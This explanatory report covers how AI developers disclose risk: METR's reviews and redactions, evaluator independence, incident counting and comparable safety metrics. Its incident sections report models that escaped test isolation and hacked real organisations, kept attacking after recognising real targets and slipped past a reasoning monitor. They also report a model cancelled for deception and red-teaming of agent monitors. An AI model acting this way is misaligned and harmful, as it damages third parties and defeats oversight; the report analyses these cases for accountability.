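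Anthropic was also revising its text while METR reviewed it. METR published its original review together with an updated one, which covered revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still thought the conclusion lacked adequate support. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to bring the public text into line with the later one. Readers who hear that an assessor has endorsed a report therefore need to know which version it read.

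### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got a much closer look at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected, Brinsa reports. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't offered them.

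In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

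Some of this evidence came from models that outsiders didn't have. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in METR's report, whose training runs ended between July and October. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. thezvi considered that a valid reading of the public data, but thought the internal models ruled it out. Before METR's report, an outsider with excellent judgement could have studied every released Claude model and still missed the change in trend.

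Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

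The redacted material matters most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October, but Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. If hiring or a single discovery caused the acceleration, it would probably fade, but if AI caused it, each new model could speed up work on the next.

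### Publishing a conclusion and publishing its evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. McCandlish added that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off and promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

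The argument has some force, because publishing a training method that doubled the speed of research could speed up every other laboratory too. But a fact that would help a competitor may also be one the public needs to judge the danger. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Anthropic's safety and commercial reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which reason was behind a given one.

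Seeing the evidence behind a conclusion lets readers look for mistakes, weigh the facts differently, and revise the answer when something new turns up. Without it, they have to decide how far to trust the people who reached the conclusion. Nobody who knew only Anthropic's February conclusion, that the risk was very low, could have caught the miscounted survey response.

Seeing the evidence also helps readers combine what they learn from different sources. Suppose an assessor reports that research at a company has doubled in speed, based on a public benchmark and some confidential training records. A reader who has already studied the benchmark and estimated a 1.5-fold speedup doesn't know how far to move towards 2. The reader should move a long way if the assessor relied mostly on the training records, but only a little if the assessor relied mostly on the benchmark. METR acknowledged that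 its redacted report left the public unable to make this kind of adjustment properly, and that people would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

Assessors can help readers a little even when they can't publish the evidence. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted, such as details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and confirmed that none of this had affected its conclusions. An assessor can also judge whether a redaction was necessary. Anthropic removed text from its 2025 pilot report on sabotage that would have increased the risk of misuse or revealed commercial secrets without enough public benefit. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed the evaluators both the full and the redacted drafts and asked for their comments on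 the redactions.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests that a developer can publish more than Anthropic did. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released data on its own research speed that was richer than the public data about Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress. The comparison is imperfect because a company with a modest speed-up has less to lose by explaining it. The developer whose methods work best has the strongest commercial reason to hide them, yet the public most needs to know about that developer.

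Critics tend to focus on companies that release data they can examine. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not released any of comparable detail and quality. Whether or not the argument is right, it leaves people at OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic, with specific numbers to defend.

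### Why METR doesn't rank the companies

METR has seen confidential information from several frontier developers at about the same time. This puts it in a better position than almost anyone to say which of them is more careful, but it has avoided doing so.

The clearest example is the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a single public report on the industry.

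The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

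The right to leave silently makes the list of participants hard to interpret. Suppose six companies join a pilot and two drop out after reading unflattering private reports. The public would read about the four that stayed and never learn that there had been six. There is no evidence that anyone left METR's pilot, but under its rules readers couldn't expect to find out if someone had.

METR also acknowledged that it had tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out such claims is ordinary editorial caution, but the high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying because it could have kept relevant facts from readers.

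METR said that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, that this had influenced the pilot's design, and that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Stricter terms might have meant fewer participants, or none, and a ranking based on one month of evidence could easily have been wrong. Still, the four reports that would help someone compare the companies are private, and the one public report was written to discourage such comparisons.

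According to Reuters, laboratories have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. Such a rule could make companies harder to compare, because no individual evaluator would be able to see two of them up close in the same period.

### The company that lets reviewers in

Much of what the public knows about gaps between public and private accounts concerns Anthropic. *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, includes five reviews of risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all of them Anthropic's. METR has done other work with OpenAI, including pre-release evaluations, but has published no review of a risk report from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

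A reader who only counted criticisms would therefore rank Anthropic last. Suppose that Alder and Cedar, two of the invented developers from the disclosure example, each publish a report, and that Alder's has four serious omissions and Cedar's has twelve. Alder invites a reviewer, who finds three of its four, while Cedar invites nobody. The public now knows of three omissions at Alder and none at Cedar, although Cedar's report has three times as many.

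One remedy is to treat a missing review as bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom would expect a sceptical buyer to do, but a company may lack one because the reviewers were busy. METR had about 30 staff when The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* profiled it in 2026. It would have needed more than 22 of those staff to study all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index at once, as closely as it studied Anthropic.

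Anthropic's willingness to admit reviewers may itself be a sign of care, but this depends on who controls publication. Suppose an honest public review, like the safeguard in the signalling example, would cost a careful company 10 and a careless one 40, and earn either of them 25 in goodwill. Only the careful company would invite a reviewer. But if both companies could block publication, the careless one could invite a reviewer, spend 5 on staff time, suppress any bad findings and still gain the goodwill, so the invitation would no longer distinguish it from the careful company.

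When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. That is to Anthropic's credit, especially given how critical the review was. But the public may never learn about a review that a company vetoes, so published reviews are a poor guide to how often companies would use a veto.

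### Money, access and the right to publish

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies, and METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But the companies give it free access to models and free tokens (the units in which they charge for using a model). In the eleven-week assessment, METR used the tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis.

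Personal ties are harder to remove. During that assessment, a co-author received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in that position to step aside, Mother Jones reports. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR had acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A METR staff member told the magazine that the group tries to limit such pressures by refusing the labs' money and being open about the terms of its investigations.

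METR depends more on access than on any one donor, because it can replace a donor but only Anthropic can give it access to the company. For this reason, some critics have questioned whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic, according to Mother Jones. METR's record only partly supports them. METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. It called one of the company's reports inadequate, said that another should have described the speed-up as roughly two, and told readers that the company had hidden most of its best evidence. But METR's own account of the four-company pilot shows that the need to maintain relationships affects its decisions.

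In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI argued with their outside evaluators over the evaluators' right to publish their findings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

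Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic was developing by 15 October. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second level, they see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. At the third, they work almost like employees, with similar publication rights. Six METR staff have third-level access, though they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, is at the first level.

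The terms of METR's 2026 projects show that formal rights are a poor guide to how much readers eventually see.

| METR's work | A company's power over the text | Redactions that METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, covering February and March | Could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, but not approve the report | None important to the conclusions, except where METR noted them |
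| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Could veto the review or redact any part | None |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed, but it removed a great deal from the assessment in which METR had seen far more. An assessor with deeper access has better grounds for its conclusions but also sees more secrets that the company has to protect. A report with many redactions may therefore rest on stronger evidence than a report with none. McCandlish described the eleven-week assessment as separate from the new embedded arrangement, so the redactions in that assessment don't show how Anthropic will apply the October terms.

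Under all of these arrangements, Anthropic chooses who reviews it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's structure that elects a majority of the company's board, could change that because it can request an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the Trust had not done so for the August report and urged it to request one next time.

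## What do incidents and insiders reveal that scheduled reports do not?

An outside reviewer who reads a company's private report can catch an omission or a weak argument, but not a failure that nobody at the company has noticed. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its biological-weapons filters had been off for eleven months, and that its models had attacked real organisations during tests. OpenAI had a similar incident during testing. In October the person who had led the writing of its safety reports resigned and publicly criticised the company's culture.

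### Eleven months without the biology filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that read conversations with a model and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. Its report on the safeguards listed real-time classifiers first and described how Anthropic would keep monitoring whether the protections were sufficient.

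From that month until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which drew on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

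Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even attackers with basic technical training. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, about nine months into the gap. It rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low", but had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible route for misuse. In August it raised the February rating to "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that this change applied to known weapons, not novel ones.

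A published test of a filter covers only the conversations that pass through it. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing, but a tenth of all dangerous requests never reach it. About 11 in every 100 dangerous requests would then get through instead of one, and the developer could still truthfully report 99 percent in its system card.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent on the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably didn't raise the real-world risk. That is plausible, although it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged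 the right conversations. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

In April, Anthropic learned of a second problem on the same platforms only because an outsider reported it. A few contractors had been using models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without biology filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

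The public heard about both problems on 14 August. Anthropic said it disclosed them partly so that other developers would check for similar gaps. When The Next Web covered the report, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have had no gaps, not looked for any, or found some and not disclosed them.

Even the August report left out at least one important incident. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review a draft of the report. The review called the draft candid but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment instead of publishing a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but the review gave readers a better idea of what was missing.

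### Real targets in simulated tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists two outside investigations that followed: a brief one by METR and a forensic report co-written by Palisade Research.

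Anthropic began checking its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a hacking exercise and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open.

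This first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of test runs. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on AI agents for the search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering files for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet properly started. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

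Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. METR has since agreed to investigate all four over an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

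Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were part of a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. Nathan Calvin's complaint about the company's statements to Congress concerned this reversal.

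The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers reran the model with clearer signs that its targets were real, it acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns. A reader of only the July account would have blamed the open connection, but the later account gives reasons to worry about the models too.

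These were tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing models. Its system cards had described milder versions of the same behaviour, but the company admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed anything this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained some signs that it was real and others that it was simulated.

Anthropic has now built a simulated test in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic isn't sure how well these figures predict real behaviour, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The company also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the original incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably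 caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The same outside partner had built all four tests, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests, not as four independent failures by models. A developer with equally reckless models might have had no incidents because it bought its tests elsewhere. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but says its models should behave well even when other protections fail.

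In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credited Anthropic with disclosing problems it didn't have to. He was less impressed by its argument that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misaligned model, because Anthropic hadn't noticed these attacks until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents a developer publishes depends on four things:

published incidents = use × true rate × chance of detection × chance of publication

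Suppose two developers each have ten million sessions with their models in a year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate per million sessions | 2 | 10 |
| Incidents that happen | 20 | 100 |
| Chance of detection | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| Incidents detected | 18 | 10 |
| Chance of publication | 100 percent | 50 percent |
| Incidents published | 18 | 5 |

Developer B has five times as many incidents as A, but A publishes more than three times as many as B. Dividing by sessions doesn't help, because both developers have the same number. If A had detected only 10 percent of its incidents the year before, it would have published 2 that year, and its count would then have risen to 18 without any change in how its models behaved.

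Something similar could happen at Anthropic. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to most internal use of its AI agents. It is also setting up a regular process for publishing, between system cards, what it learns about its models' behaviour. Both changes could raise its published count in 2027 even if its models improve.

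Outsiders rarely learn how likely a developer is to detect an incident, but Anthropic's searches give some idea. Before July 2026, its ordinary monitoring had caught none of the four known incidents, and its first dedicated search caught three. The search's true detection rate may be lower than 75 percent, because there may be other incidents that no search has found.

Counts also depend on what a company treats as one incident. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, so Anthropic's four incidents could equally be counted as seven. The filter gap could be counted as one failure or as 133 million unfiltered exchanges. Rates are just as hard to interpret, since three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is about 0.008 per million. The second rate is thousands of times lower because Anthropic searched a much larger and mostly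 unrelated set of records.

The disclosure laws have not yet produced any public incident figures, and California's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. Even then, the state's figures may leave out the most informative cases. The law did not cover the hack involving OpenAI's models. The filter gap probably falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident too, because it caused no known injury.

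For now, the public depends mostly on voluntary disclosure and journalists. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had compromised three companies in the spring of 2026. A count based only on companies' announcements could easily omit such a case.

### The penalty for candour

The US Federal Trade Commission soon subpoenaed the two companies that had disclosed their models' attacks. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency had confirmed issuing the subpoenas in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to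 Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month.

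The regulators have good reason to investigate, since the attacks had victims. But other developers may conclude that searching 481 million transcripts and publishing the results invites subpoenas. Anthropic faced a milder consequence after raising its rating of misalignment risk to "low" in August. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff disagreed about the change, but most of the press coverage led with the higher rating.

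Penalties can discourage a company from looking for failures. Suppose there is an even chance that a company has a failure it doesn't know about. A search costs 2 and would certainly find any such failure. The fine is 100 whether the company admits the failure or someone else exposes it, and outsiders expose one hidden failure in five. If the company searches and reports what it finds, its expected cost is 2 plus half of 100, or 52. If it doesn't search, its expected cost is half of one-fifth of 100, or 10, so not searching is much cheaper.

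Cutting the fine for admitted failures to 10 would reduce the expected cost of searching to 7, so the company would do better to search. The example leaves out the benefit of fixing the problem, which gives any company some reason to search.

Abolishing the fine for admitted failures would encourage developers to search even harder for them. But a developer that could leave its filters off for a year, publish an apology and face no consequences would have less reason to check the filters next time, and its rivals would have little reason to learn from the mistake.

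American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reported promptly. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could reduce penalties for failures that a developer found, fixed and reported itself, and keep them high for concealing a failure or repeating it.

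This works only if hidden failures have a reasonable chance of being exposed. If outsiders in the example exposed one failure in twenty instead of one in five, the expected cost of not searching would fall to 2.5, and even the reduced fine of 10 would discourage a search. Employees are among the people most likely to know about a hidden failure.

### What David Robinson said about OpenAI

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, he was also the lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra system card, which disclosed many unfavourable findings.

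Robinson complained mainly about things that a system card doesn't normally cover. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports his written view that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He could have stayed and pushed for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy with current work that it had little time for them. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without meltdowns.

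Robinson also criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but that much more capable agents needed far more redundancy. He said AI companies don't yet have the kind of infrastructure that airports have, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because other protections catch the mistake.

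Redundancy is hard to see in a list of test results. Suppose one developer relies on a single check that fails once in 100 times, and another uses two independent checks that each fail that often. The second developer's checks will both fail only once in 10,000 times. In a typical year the two companies might publish equally clean reports, although the first is a hundred times more likely to miss a given mistake. The second check would help less if the same exhausted team ran both.

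OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that spokesperson Drew Pusateri also listed stronger security in research and testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring.

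Recent evidence supported part of this reply. Five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on alignment tests and showed more deception. A company that always put launches first would not have done that. But the decision doesn't address Robinson's criticism about missing expertise, and a company can stop one bad launch while still rushing the others.

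Some former colleagues supported him. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, called his central criticism "substantial and correct" and said he had no preformed opinions about existential risk. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser and first author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He objected to releasing products with known flaws when doing so didn't speed up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the approach had been a huge success. If AI was now too dangerous to scale much further, roon argued, the company would have learned this through iterative deployment.

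### How far to trust insiders

An insider's account may be incomplete, mistaken or self-interested. Robinson worked mainly on transparency, so he saw closely how launches happened but may have known less about technical work elsewhere in the company. He had also hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) asked in its headline whether he was a reliable narrator. Others have alleged that some public resignations are part of a coordinated effort to encourage government intervention, but the people accused deny this.

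Another common objection to insiders' accounts is about money. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes calls for people who leave AI companies over safety to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but wealth doesn't make an account false. Someone who still owns shares could lose money by criticising the company, which makes the criticism more credible, while someone who has sold them can speak more freely.

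Employers can also limit what insiders reveal. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Achiam said researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal. Without knowing that, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting legitimate secrets or discouraging people from raising concerns.

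Second-hand accounts add further uncertainty. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each area of risk reported to its head of safety. The Next Web based *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on the newspaper's report, and acknowledged in a correction that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams now handled areas such as biology and hacking, but they disagreed about whether that amounted to disbanding the team.

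Insiders' accounts are also a poor basis for ranking companies. Robinson could describe OpenAI's launches in detail, but he could not see Google's or Anthropic's as closely. If nobody at another developer resigns in protest, the staff may be satisfied with its safety work, or they may be worried about their careers or bound by stricter contracts.

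## What information would make comparisons meaningful?

David Robinson could describe OpenAI's launches because he had worked on them. A policymaker comparing several developers needs the same facts about all of them, collected in the same way. The table lists seven questions a policymaker might ask and the information that would answer each one.

| Question | Information needed | Common unit | Who could verify it | Can it be public? |
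|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer keep its commitments? | A dated list of every commitment, with its original wording, any changes and the outcome | Share of commitments kept as first worded | An outside auditor; any reader, for promises to publish | Yes |
| How does its model score on a common test? | One tester's results for every developer's model, with the same tools, effort and rule for refusals | Percentage correct, beside experts' scores on the same version | SecureBio or a government testing centre | Scores yes, questions no |
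| How strong are its safeguards? | How much use passes through them, and how long a skilled team takes to get past them | Percentage of sessions covered; expert hours per serious weakness | An outside team of attackers | Figures yes, methods no |
| How does it use models internally? | Computing power that AI agents use for their own research, how much of their output people check, and what agents may do without approval | Percentage of computing power; percentage of outputs checked | Government examiners, or evaluators working inside the company | Rounded figures only |
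| How often do things go wrong? | Incidents by severity, the number of sessions searched, and how many staged incidents the monitors caught | Incidents per million sessions | Investigators who can read the transcripts | Rates and summaries |
| Who can stop a release? | Who has the power, when they tried to use it, and who overruled them | Delays requested and granted | An auditor who can read the minutes | Yes |
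| What share of resources goes to safety? | Staff and computing power by team, with one definition of safety work | Percentage of research staff and of computing power | An auditor with payroll and computing records | Rounded figures |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI has taken over the work of AI research. Several measures in the table come from that list, including how computing power is divided, how many researchers are on each team and which actions AI agents may take without approval. Internal use needs its own row because companies often use new models for research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on a workshop of experts.

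The share of a company's resources that goes to safety depends on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company with 100 of its 1,000 researchers on safety teams has a share of 10 percent. If it relabels 60 other researchers who train models to follow instructions as safety staff, the share rises to 16 percent without any change in their work. Headcount will also become less informative as AI agents do more of the research, so computing power may become the better measure.

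### Making the figures comparable

Two exercises by METR look similar but don't support a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and had also found new weaknesses. The second exercise had twice as many attackers, took place months later and may have covered more of the company's monitoring. A fair comparison would require equally skilled teams to spend the same amount of time, in the same month, attacking the same range of systems, and to count weaknesses by the same rule.

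Readers need to know which dates each report covers because models change quickly. METR used the same window for all four companies in its pilot, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research came out on 5 November but concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. A reader who compared that review with another company's November report would be comparing two different stages of the technology.

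Incident counts can be compared only if we know how much use they came from. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of people's real work with coding agents to find out how often the agents misbehave. Using real transcripts also avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. But a sample of that size is only large enough to measure common misbehaviour. If a search of 8,600 transcripts found no serious incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 350 per million. Samples of that size would probably show no serious incidents for either a developer with 2 per million sessions or one with 10.

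A developer should also list the tests that found nothing, the tests it abandoned and those that made its product look weak. Chan and colleagues expect companies that do well on AI research tests to publish their results voluntarily, but warn that companies may leave out weak results.

Changing commitments can distort a company's record. Suppose a company made 20 dated promises, kept 12, missed 2 and reworded the other 6 before they came due. If it met all 6 reworded promises, it kept 90 percent of its commitments by the current wording but only 60 percent by the original. Some of the changes may have been sensible, so readers need to see both versions and the reason for each change.

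Finally, a reader of a redacted document needs to know whether the missing text would change the conclusion. METR now puts a short statement about this at the top of its reviews. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 proposes that someone with only the public version of a risk report should reach a similar overall conclusion about risk to someone with all the company's information.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed on whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research, but both rated the risk as low. A redaction statement that covered only the overall rating might therefore miss this difference. A useful statement would also cover every threshold that triggers a safeguard.

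### Two developers with the same framework

Suppose two hypothetical developers, Tarn and Wexley, publish identically worded frameworks. Both promise to monitor their AI agents for serious misbehaviour, to have people review every change AI makes to safety-critical code, and to let a safety committee recommend delaying a release. Both truthfully report that they kept all three promises.

Comparing incident counts requires knowing what share of incidents each developer catches. Suppose Tarn and Wexley each run six million sessions in a year, and Tarn finds 12 serious incidents while Wexley finds 6. An outside team then secretly stages 50 incidents at each company. Tarn's monitors catch 40 and Wexley's catch 10. If real incidents are as easy to catch as staged ones, Tarn had about 15 real incidents (12 divided by 0.8) and Wexley had about 30 (6 divided by 0.2). Fifty staged incidents give only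 a rough estimate, and Wexley's total could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 53, but even 18 is more than Tarn's estimated 15.

The companies also differ in how carefully they review code, though both can say that people reviewed every change. In an eight-hour day, Tarn's 40 reviewers handle 2,000 changes, which gives them almost ten minutes for each. Wexley's 10 reviewers handle 4,000 and have 72 seconds for each.

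The safety committees at Tarn and Wexley each asked for three delays in the past two years. Tarn's chief executive agreed to all three, and Wexley's refused all three. Neither company broke its framework, which only let the committee make recommendations. The number of requests matters because a committee that never asked for a delay may have had no reason to.

A policymaker who knew the detection rate, the time per review and what happened to the committee's requests would have good reason to think Tarn was the more careful company. The choice would be harder if Tarn had better monitors and Wexley had a more powerful committee, but the policymaker would at least know what the trade-off was.

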